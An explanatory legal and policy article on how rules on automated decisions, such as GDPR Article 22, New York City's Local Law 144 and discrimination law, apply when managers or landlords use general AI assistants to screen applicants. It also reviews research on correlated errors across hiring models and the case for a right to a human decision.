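# General AI assistants and automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing

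## The request, the people involved and the kinds of rule

A general AI assistant is an AI system that a company offers for many purposes, usually through a chat window. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use these assistants to write, program and look things up. Some also use them to judge whom to interview or promote, which tenant to accept, or which borrower is likely to repay. Their developers did not build or audit them specifically for such judgements. The EU, the UK, New York City and several American states have special rules for these judgements when a machine makes or influences them. Legislators wrote most of those rules with specialised software in mind, so it is unclear how they apply to a request typed into a general assistant.

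A simple case illustrates most of the difficulties. A manager with one vacancy pastes forty applicants' CVs and the job advertisement into a general assistant and asks for the best five.

### Who is involved, and what the conversation contains

The manager is the user. Her employer is the deployer, meaning the organisation or professional that uses an AI system in its own work. The provider is the company that develops the assistant and puts it on the market. The forty applicants are the affected persons. They have the most to lose from the answer but are normally absent from the conversation and may never learn of it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, heard in focus groups that jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI and automation (*Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions*, 2026).

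One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a private landlord who screens her own tenants is both user and deployer. Roles can also change. Under the EU AI Act, a user may take on a provider's duties by using a general assistant for a high-risk purpose, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

The assistant can see the CVs, the advertisement, the manager's wording and any instructions that the provider or the employer set in advance. From these it can tell that someone is hiring, and often roughly where. But it cannot see most of the facts that determine the legal position, such as whether the manager will read the other thirty-five CVs, whether a colleague will check the list, whether anyone has notified the applicants, or whether an auditor has ever tested the system for this use.

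The assistant can ask the manager questions, but it cannot check the answers, and the manager may not know them. SHRM, an American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. By its count, 19 of the most populous states had laws or regulations on employers' use of AI by February 2026, and 57% of the respondents working in those states did not know about these rules.

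Her authority is just as hard to establish from the text. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four large language models, the type of AI behind these assistants, as CV screeners. In their design, the surrounding software identifies the user and tells the model what she may do, regardless of what she claims in her message. An ordinary chat window usually has no such software, so a claim like "I am head of recruitment" is unverified.

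### How often people make such requests

Good figures are scarce. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* drew press attention in 2025. Resume Builder, a commercial CV-writing site, commissioned the survey from the polling platform Pollfish, which questioned 1,342 US managers online in June 2025. About 65% of them used AI at work, and 94% of that group used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of the AI users, 53% said they relied most on ChatGPT. About one in five said they often or always let AI make decisions without human input.

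These numbers are only a starting point for further research. The sponsor has a commercial interest in the subject, and the questions concerned existing staff, so they give no rate for job applicants. The law firm Proskauer, in *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks of Unsanctioned AI Use*, introduced the findings with the words "If a recent survey is to be believed", but still drew the useful point that managers may be doing this more than their employers realise. The user and the deployer are then separate parties, and the organisation that owes most of the legal duties may not know that anyone has triggered them.

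SHRM's survey found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, a lower and probably sounder figure. It covers AI tools in general, including software that extracts data from CVs or schedules interviews, so the share using a general chatbot to compare applicants must be smaller, but the survey doesn't show by how much. Usage data from a provider are no more precise. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), management tasks account for 4% of Claude sessions, but that category includes far more than judging people.

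Interviews at least confirm that the CV case is realistic. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, spoke to 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025, and 14 of them listed ChatGPT among the tools they actively used. One, a chief executive, said she had been reluctant to take an applicant but hired her after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well in take-home tests. Another recruiter asked ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and a job description. The researchers had picked people who already used generative AI in hiring, so the 14 out of 22 can't be used to estimate how many recruiters in general use ChatGPT.

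### Four kinds of rule

Few laws make a decision unlawful simply because it is automated. Legislators have used four kinds of rule, and each applies differently to the manager's request.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main example of a prohibition with exceptions. It forbids solely automated decisions (those with no meaningful human involvement) that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes the decision necessary, or a law authorises it. Suppose the manager invites the five and rejects the other thirty-five without opening their CVs. Those rejections rest entirely on the machine's output, so the employer needs one of the exceptions. If she instead reads all forty CVs with care and treats the list as one opinion among several, the prohibition probably does not apply, even though she typed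 the same request and received the same answer.

Some rules set preconditions for using a tool. New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the employer has notified candidates beforehand. It is hard to say whether a chat assistant counts as an AEDT. If it does, the manager probably breaks the law as soon as she uses the list, because improvised uses of a chatbot are hardly ever audited. Sending the rejected applicants a thoughtful explanation would not fix that. The same request would have been lawful with the audit and notice in place.

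**A duty triggered by use.** Under this kind of rule, the manager may ask and may act on the answer, but acting on it creates duties for her employer. The UK moved to this model in 2026. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the UK's version of Article 22 largely prohibited automated decision-making until 5 February, and employers may now use it subject to safeguards and a right to challenge the result. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment note that the old restrictions still apply to decisions based partly or entirely on special category data, such as information about health or religion. So rejecting thirty-five applications unread was presumptively unlawful in January 2026 but permissible in March, if the employer tells the applicants about the automated decision and lets them contest it and obtain human intervention.

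In American housing, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a tenant-screening company's report must send an adverse action notice, whether software or a person read the report. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* points out that without the notice, applicants cannot find and correct errors that will also affect their next application. The hiring manager would have to send comparable notices if she rejected someone because of a background report from such a company. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warns that property owners may struggle to explain the basis of a decision when an algorithm did the screening.

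**General law.** Discrimination law applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. If the manager adds "and leave out anyone close to retirement", she has the same age discrimination problem as if she had given the instruction to a junior colleague. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, because it disadvantages a protected group. Georgetown Law gives the example of screening tenants by arrest records. An arrest does not show that anyone committed a crime, and American police arrest racial minorities disproportionately. GAO records that federal agencies have already taken legal action over discriminatory advertising on rental platforms under the Fair Housing Act, which is not specific to AI.

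This last problem would remain without the assistant. Roy and colleagues cite field experiments in the United States and India that documented discrimination by human screeners. When they varied the names on otherwise equivalent CVs, they found little or no bias in the four models they tested, but other studies they review found racial and gender disparities in language models. The evidence is mixed on whether people or language models screen more fairly, and general law does not depend on which is fairer.

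The prohibition, the precondition and the British safeguards can be called automation-sensitive rules, because they apply when a machine makes or shapes the judgement. Discrimination law applies whether or not a machine is involved. All of these rules can apply to the same request, and complying with one doesn't ensure compliance with the others, since an audited tool can still discriminate and a fair one can still lack the required audit.

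### From fact to execution

Automation-sensitive rules apply differently depending on how much of the judgement the machine takes over. "Using AI to hire" doesn't specify this, so it helps to separate five steps, from supplying information to acting on a conclusion.

| Step | The forty CVs | A flat with several applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Giving facts | List each applicant's degrees, languages and dates of employment | List each applicant's stated income and moving date |
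| Giving an assessment | Score each CV against the advertisement | Rate how reliably each applicant would pay |
| Recommending | Name the best five, or rank all forty | Name the applicant to accept |
| Deciding | The list settles who goes forward, with no real human consideration | The named applicant gets the flat, with no real human consideration |
| Carrying out a decision | Send the rejections and book the interviews | Send the refusals and the lease |

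The manager asked for a recommendation. She could have asked the assistant to do less, and the law often regulates such uses more lightly. DLA Piper reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, tools that only structure CV data or detect duplicates may fall outside the high-risk category if they do not affect the substance of the decision. Tools that filter, score or rank candidates will typically count as high-risk.

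Facts and assessments are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Dates of employment are facts, but "years of relevant experience" depends on someone deciding what is relevant. If the assistant decides, what looks like a table of data contains an assessment. Surati and colleagues saw this happen on a larger scale. Their recruiters mostly regarded AI as help with low-level tasks, but it wrote the job descriptions, drew up the scoring rubrics and summarised the interviews. One recruiter passed AI summaries on to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely go back to the transcript. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best answer can lead to her rejection even if nobody asked for a recommendation.

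The form of the request also affects the quality of the judgement. Roy and colleagues tested six formats on 210 CVs for 14 job roles: yes-or-no decisions, graded categories, numerical scores, assessments of each qualification, comparisons of two CVs, and rankings of a list. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. Comparisons were sensitive to the order in which the CVs appeared, which is a problem for a manager who pastes them in as they arrived. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and Shen (2026) built pairs of CVs in which one candidate was known to be stronger. Many of the models they tested did not consistently choose that candidate.

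The same output can be a recommendation or a decision, depending on how it is used. The five names are a recommendation if the manager weighs them against the other thirty-five CVs and a decision if she does not. Roy and colleagues make the same point about their formats. A yes-or-no verdict may wait for human approval, while an assessment of qualifications may feed a rule that selects people automatically.

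Organisations misjudge this step. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Some thought their tools only supported decisions. The employers were volunteers and this was not an audit, so the finding is a warning and doesn't reliably show how common the problem is, but the interviews by Surati and colleagues fit it well. One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. She also said she still felt in control, since the bot did only what she told it.

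Carrying out a decision used to require separate software. An assistant with access to the manager's email and calendar can now send the rejections itself, so she loses the pause in which she might have opened a few more CVs. However, an automatic rejection does not always mean that a machine has made a decision. Some employers in the ICO's study asked applicants fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had the right to work in the UK, and the system removed everyone who answered no. The ICO does not consider this outcome a "decision", because the system enforces a static rule without evaluating the person. A general assistant probably could not often rely on that reasoning. If it is told to drop everyone without the required experience, it has to interpret forty differently worded CVs, which is much closer to evaluation than to checking a yes-or-no answer.

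## Why the law treats a machine's judgement differently from a person's

If the manager skimmed the forty CVs and rejected all but five on instinct, no rule on automated decisions would apply to her. If an assistant picked the same five and she rejected the rest unread, several such rules might apply. The rejected applicants are in the same position either way, so the difference in legal treatment needs a justification. Legislators and scholars mostly rely on five arguments.

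| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated error | Many employers rely on the same or similar models. A model repeats its mistake about a person, while different people make different mistakes. Rejection everywhere is far worse than rejection once. | The law should watch or limit shared models, even if each is as accurate as a person. |
| Reasons | Someone refused a job, loan or home needs to know why. People can give their reasons and machines cannot. | A machine should not decide unless someone can supply real reasons. |
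| Dignity | When much is at stake, a person has a claim to individual consideration. A machine only compares her with patterns in data about others. | A person should make the decision, or at least examine it. |
| Accountability | Someone must answer for a harmful decision. When a machine decides, the user, deployer and provider can each blame another. | The law should settle in advance who answers. |
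| Hidden discrimination | A model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Its output looks neutral, and each applicant sees only her own result. | Employers should have to test such tools and disclose their use. |

### Correlated error

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Later authors also apply the term to similar algorithms. The concern is that decision-makers will make the same mistakes. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects good candidates 20% of the time. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same result for her, the probability is 0.2, or one in five.

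If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, a qualified person who applies to all ten will get two wrong rejections on average, whether the employers share one model or decide independently. An auditor who checked each employer's error rate separately would therefore see no difference. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure that detects the difference. It divides the share of people who are rejected everywhere by the share that independent decisions would produce. A result of 1 means no more exclusion than chance, and the ten employers with one model score almost two million.

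Real markets lie somewhere between these extremes. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied records of 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, which scored how applicants played online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for every one, more than independent decisions would produce. The vendor used 42 of its models for more than one company, so an applicant could apply to two companies and receive a single evaluation. But when the researchers had about a thousand applicants scored by 495 models, even the least successful applicant got a positive recommendation from 52 of them. Applicants would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

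The argument also assumes that human employers make independent mistakes. To check this, the same researchers reanalysed a field experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of universal rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce. This probably overstates how independent human judgement is. The economists had made the CVs about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on who was weak, whereas real applicants differ a good deal. Some of the companies may also have used screening software. Human managers agree with each other to some extent, as the 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues acknowledges, because their companies have similar needs and they share some prejudices.

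There is similar evidence about language models, which Pymetrics did not use. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each picked one model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' decisions had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job. But even with different models, the decisions were far from independent, and the more accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

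In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether post-training, the later stage of development that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, makes models reject the same applicants. They asked ten openly available models to choose between pairs of applicants, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models preferred the rival more often than not. The excluded share rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which employers would welcome, but the post-trained models also excluded more older applicants (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%). These were mid-sized models reading short profiles, so the exact rates may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude reading full CVs.

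Is this exclusion a harm, or just competition? Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that if the number of vacancies is fixed, a shared algorithm can change who is left without a job but cannot increase how many people are. In their model, applicants the shared algorithm favours get offers from every employer and take the job they like best, so applicants do better on average than they would if each employer evaluated them independently. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated market.

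This is a good objection to the claim that monoculture makes applicants in general worse off, but it barely applies to the candidate in the calculation above. Strong applicants are more likely to end up with nothing under monoculture in Peng and Garg's model too, and Peng and Garg say their results do not address the spread of racial or socioeconomic bias. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, locate the wrong in being shut out of all work, which, unlike a single refusal, keeps a person from taking part in society as an equal. If they are right, a better average for everyone else is not enough to show that monoculture is acceptable.

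Employers can lose as well. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. If both use the same ranking, the second firm must take that ranking's second choice, whereas a ranking of its own would give it a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm has reason to adopt an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's human evaluator, yet both would hire better people if neither adopted it. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that this loss is limited, because firms choosing selfishly still obtain at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. Their proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A model with a systematic bias can break that assumption, and if it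 does so badly enough, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Reasons

A rejected applicant who is told the reason can correct errors, as tenants can when they receive adverse action notices. She can also learn which qualification she lacks, or that the reason was unlawful.

A court can question a manager about her decision, compare her answers with her notes and hold her to them, which it cannot do with a machine. The ability to give reasons is a weaker basis for treating the two differently, because managers often reject applicants without any explanation, and the explanations they do give may be false. For example, a manager who dislikes an applicant's accent can write "insufficient experience".

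A general assistant complicates this further because it writes fluent reasons on request. If someone asks why applicant 23 ranked below applicant 5, it generates a plausible new explanation, and nothing guarantees that this describes what produced the ranking. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada that has the same problem. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then drafts an analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she has to revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing is less trouble. The stated aim was to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would get a decision with written reasons, but perhaps no person would have reasoned through the case.

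So the argument supports a duty to have genuine reasons, which is a weaker requirement than a ban on machines. The manager could meet that duty by reading the CVs of the people she is about to reject and noting why each falls short, whatever the assistant suggested.

### Individual consideration

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

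Taylor's story mainly shows that she deserved a correct decision, which a better database would have given her, though many people would say she deserved a human one. The dignity argument needs a stronger claim, that something would have been wrong even if the check had been accurate. Solove and Matsumi (2023) defend a view like this in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They reject the common argument that flawed human judgement justifies handing decisions to machines, because they think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

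Considering people individually can mean paying attention to detail, which a general assistant may do better than a tired recruiter. The assistant can process every line of all forty CVs, including the sentence that explains a two-year gap, while the recruiter may go by job titles and universities. It can also mean consideration by someone who understands how a refusal will affect the applicant's life. The assistant probably doesn't provide that, but a recruiter who skims a CV for ten seconds hardly does either. The dignity argument therefore also applies to much ordinary human hiring, which the law allows.

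The law's different treatment of machines may also rest on attitudes that will change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. Acting on the preference can also lead to worse decisions. Huq recalls that in 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The people who made the decisions instead found defective pipes far less often.

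### Who answers for the decision

Discrimination law binds the employer whether or not it uses a machine, so the legal gap in accountability is smaller than argued. The difficulty is mostly practical. An employer cannot explain a decision if it doesn't know that a manager used a chatbot, and the chatbot's provider doesn't know there was a vacancy.

Clear responsibility and good records would fix much of this without requiring a person to decide. Adding a person can make it worse if she takes the blame for results she has no time to check.

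It is harder to hold anyone responsible for correlated errors. Suppose ten employers use the same model and all reject the same good candidate. Each can defend its own decision, and none of them alone excluded her from the market. Bommasani and colleagues note that no single organisation causes this outcome and that one organisation acting alone cannot always correct it. If anyone is to be held responsible, it will have to be the provider or a regulator that can see decisions across employers.

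### Hidden discrimination

American regulators compare the rate at which a process selects each group with the rate for the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8, if statistically significant, is evidence of adverse impact. Across all positions in the pymetrics records, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which is above the threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The games contained no names or other overt demographic information, and the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model. A tool can therefore disadvantage a group even when its maker tries to prevent it, and the disadvantage may not show in an average across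 positions.

Yet the researchers found the problem because software had made the recommendations and the vendor had kept them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) see this as a general advantage of algorithms. They argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that, with appropriate requirements in place, an investigator can examine the whole decision process and find out much more easily whether discrimination occurred. A human manager who is shown the same CV twice under different names may remember the first one. Bone and colleagues could run this kind of test on software, and put 121,600 queries to each model, varying only the signals of race, gender and age within each set.

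Automation hides discrimination from the applicant but can reveal it to an auditor who has access and a duty to look, so the argument supports audits better than it supports bans. It applies less well to a general assistant than to a vendor's fixed model. An auditor can test the assistant with standard prompts, but a manager using it writes her own prompt and can delete the conversation, and the provider may later update the model.

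### A right to a human decision, or a right to contest

The opponents of special rules have a strong case. People are biased. In the field experiment with fictional applications, 21% of the firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias. People are also inconsistent, and the correlated-error argument depends on that inconsistency. The good candidate who applies to ten employers is safe because they make different mistakes, but this also means that each result depends partly on who opens her application. Perfectly consistent treatment would take away her ten independent chances. Models may also be getting better at assessing applicants. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, measures of how well an applicant matched the job explained 16.5% of the variation in post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% before post-training, while race, gender and age together explained only 1.6%.

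Huq accepts much of this case and asks what could justify a right to a human decision. The idea already has some legal force, best known through Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin also held that a computed risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning behind the decision, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them justifies the right in general. In his view, a person always takes part, because people design and train the machines, so the dispute is about when that happens.

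He proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A tool is well calibrated if its predictions come true as often as it implies, so about 80% of the borrowers it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. This standard is attractive for a lender with thousands of past loans. Shany (2023), who studies how advocates and lawmakers justify new human rights, still treats the right to a human decision as only putative.

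When *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) was published, American proposals concentrated on governing AI systems in advance, for example through audits. The paper argues that individuals should also have a right to contest a decision, modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must normally give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them. An employer could still use a machine, but a rejected applicant could reach someone able to change the result. Taylor would have benefited without having to show that machines are worse than people. Other applicants may benefit too, because a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* observes of government systems.

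Contestation, however, puts the work on the person who has just lost, and she can't challenge a machine's decision if she doesn't know that a machine made it. It also does little about correlated error, because each of her ten appeals would go to an employer that sees only its own file. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* recommends recognising group rights to contest, which would help with patterns that no individual can see. On the whole, contestation answers the arguments from reasons and accountability better than a right to a human decision does, provided that people are first told that a machine made the decision.

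### One employer and twelve applicants

Suppose a dental practice needs a receptionist, receives twelve applications and asks a chatbot for the best three. Which of the arguments still apply?

Correlated error is mostly not a concern if only one practice does this, because a mistake then loses an applicant one chance, as a human mistake would. It becomes a concern if thousands of small employers put similar requests to the same few models, which could happen without any of them signing a contract with a vendor or knowing about the others. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that outcomes can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to a shared algorithm's scores. If every firm just interviews the top scorers, as a small practice does when it follows the chatbot's list, each applicant gets the same answer everywhere. Differences between advertisements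 and prompts should reduce this agreement somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. The practice can't solve the problem by itself. Bone and colleagues suggest that central regulators should measure how far different firms' biases coincide, and it is more sensible to give regulators that duty.

The claim to reasons doesn't depend on volume, because a rejected applicant has the same interest in knowing why at a small practice as at a large company. With twelve CVs, which the practice manager could read in an hour, giving reasons would take little work. The same goes for individual consideration, for those who accept that argument. Efficiency, the usual excuse for automation, has little weight here. Huq considers machine decisions feasible where volume is high and there is enough historical data for good predictions, and the practice has neither. His preferred remedy would also be hard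 to apply, since no one can calibrate a ranking of receptionists on the handful that one practice has hired.

Assigning accountability is fairly simple if the owner typed the request herself, because she is both user and deployer. It is harder if an employee typed it on a personal account.

Discrimination is still possible with twelve applicants, but comparing selection rates afterwards would show nothing useful about either the chatbot or the owner. The pymetrics researchers left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and the practice will never reach that number. The owner could still change the names or graduation dates on a few CVs and rerun the request several times to see whether the list changes. This check is crude, and an unchanged list would not prove the chatbot fair, but she could not test her own judgement the same way.

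## Article 22 of the GDPR and decisions made solely by machine

The GDPR has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018, but the idea behind its Article 22 dates back at least to a 1995 EU directive. That directive gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, and listed performance at work, creditworthiness and reliability among the things a machine might evaluate. Under the GDPR, the controller must comply, meaning whoever determines why and how to process the data. For the forty CVs, that is normally the manager's employer.

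### When Article 22 applies

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, reads the word broadly. A decision can come before the last step in a process. If the manager interviews the five shortlisted applicants and chooses carefully among them, a person makes the decision about those five. But the other thirty-five were already rejected when the shortlist was made, and her careful interviews do not change that decision.

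The decision must also rest "solely" on automated processing, which can be the case even when a person is involved. In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the machine's output. They said the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, so having an assistant spread the five interviews over two afternoons would not qualify. Ending a tenancy has a legal effect because it changes the tenant's rights. Rejecting a job applicant usually doesn't, since she had no right to the job, but it can affect her just as much. The GDPR's recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that explain the law and guide its interpretation but are not binding, help show what counts as significant.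 Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples. It does not mention private renting, but refusing someone a home probably qualifies too.

If any of these conditions is missing, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does. The employer still needs a lawful basis for pasting forty people's CVs into a chatbot and has to tell those people what it does with their data.

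### A prohibition or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. Suppose a manager lets an AI assistant reject thirty-five job applicants without reading their applications herself. If Article 22 is a prohibition, she breaks the law with the first rejection, unless an exception applies, whereas if it is a right, she may continue until one of the applicants objects.

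The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right to object, because it speaks of a right and stands in the chapter on individuals' rights. Luca Tosoni defended this reading in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021). The exceptions favour reading it as a prohibition. One of them allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, which would be almost pointless if such decisions were lawful until someone objected. There is also a practical argument for a prohibition, since rejected applicants rarely know that a machine rejected them and so few could invoke a right to object.

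In its December 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which can be breached even if no one invokes it.

### The exceptions

The first exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person concerned. The authorities' 2018 guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may find it practically impossible to draw up a shortlist without first sifting them automatically. An employer with forty CVs would struggle to justify this, since a manager could read them in an afternoon.

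The second exception applies if EU or national law authorises the automated decision and lays down safeguards. Recital 71 gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example. The law has to authorise the automated decision itself, so an employer's general freedom to choose its staff is not enough.

The third exception, explicit consent, is a weak basis for hiring decisions because consent must be freely given, and an applicant may reasonably fear that she will lose the job if she refuses. A prospective tenant in a city with few vacant flats may have the same fear about losing a home. In the manager's case, nobody has asked the applicants for their consent either, because they sent their CVs before she thought of using an assistant.

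An employer that relies on contract or consent must still offer safeguards, including at least the applicant's right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the employer relies on a law instead, that law must contain the safeguards.

The rules are stricter for special category (sensitive) data, which includes data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent, or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

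CVs contain more special category data than employers may expect. An applicant might explain a gap by mentioning cancer treatment, or list experience chairing a union branch or volunteering for a mosque. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the rules on special category data also cover information that reveals such facts indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. A manager who pastes complete CVs into an assistant cannot easily show that it ignored this information, so removing it beforehand is safer than telling the assistant to disregard it.

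### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict how likely people are to meet their payment obligations, and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

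If that argument had succeeded, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, could have refused on the ground that it had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision generally could not explain the score. The Court closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract.

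The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The test therefore depends on how the recipient uses scores in practice, and a contract term calling the score only advisory would not settle it.

### A score of 72 out of 100

Suppose a recruiter asks a general assistant to score each CV from 0 to 100. The scoring is profiling because it is automated processing that evaluates a person. Whether Article 22 applies depends on what the recruiter does with the scores and who she works for.

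If someone who works for the employer invites every applicant who scores 70 or more and rejects the rest without reading their applications, the employer has made solely automated decisions about the applicants below 70. The SCHUFA judgment is hardly needed here, because the same organisation produced the score and acted on it.

The judgment matters more if she works for a recruitment agency. An agency that sends the forty scores to a client, which then interviews only the top five, is in a similar position to SCHUFA. It could not safely argue that the client decides, because producing the scores may itself be the decision. The Court ruled on credit scores, so another court would have to extend the ruling, but its reasoning about the gap in protection applies equally well to recruitment.

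An assistant's score also differs from SCHUFA's, which was a probability derived from data about how other people had paid. The assistant's 72 is not the probability of anything, and another run might produce 68. The score is therefore a worse basis for a decision, but a decision based on it is no less automated.

An employer can make both solely automated and human decisions about the same batch of CVs. Many recruiters would read the highest-scoring CVs closely and reject the lowest-scoring ones without reading them. An applicant who scored 40 would then be rejected on the score alone, even though a person assessed the applicant who scored 85. Article 22 protects individuals, so the employer can't defend that rejection by pointing to the care it took over the higher-scoring applicant.

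### Business accounts, personal accounts and private landlords

With a business account, the roles are fairly clear. Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller because it decides to score the applicants. The assistant's provider is normally a processor because it handles the CVs on the employer's instructions under a contract. The employer needs the exception under Article 22 and owes the applicants the safeguards.

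If the manager uses her personal account, the employer probably remains the controller, because she is filling its vacancy as part of her job. The employer would not easily escape liability even if it had forbidden such use or did not know about it. In a 2024 case against the German legal database company juris, the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid liability for damage merely by blaming a person who acted under its authority. If the manager uses the CVs for her own purposes, she becomes a controller herself.

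A personal account also changes the provider's position. Providers of consumer services commonly act as controllers for some purposes, such as security or improving their models, and no contract between the provider and the employer protects the applicants' data. The provider resembles SCHUFA only weakly, in that its model produced the score. Unlike SCHUFA, which built a business on scoring people's creditworthiness, the provider of a general assistant did not choose to score these applicants and does not know that the vacancy exists. The comparison would be stronger for a company that sold a ready-made candidate-scoring feature and itself determined how to use the applicants' data.

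A private landlord who lets an assistant choose her tenant probably has to comply with Article 22. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but the Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014) it refused to apply the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. Recital 18 limits the exemption to activities with no connection to a professional or commercial activity, and letting a flat is commercial even if the landlord owns only one. Someone looking for a flatmate to share her own home has a better claim to the exemption, particularly if she makes no profit, but her case is less certain.

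### What the controller has to explain

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment.

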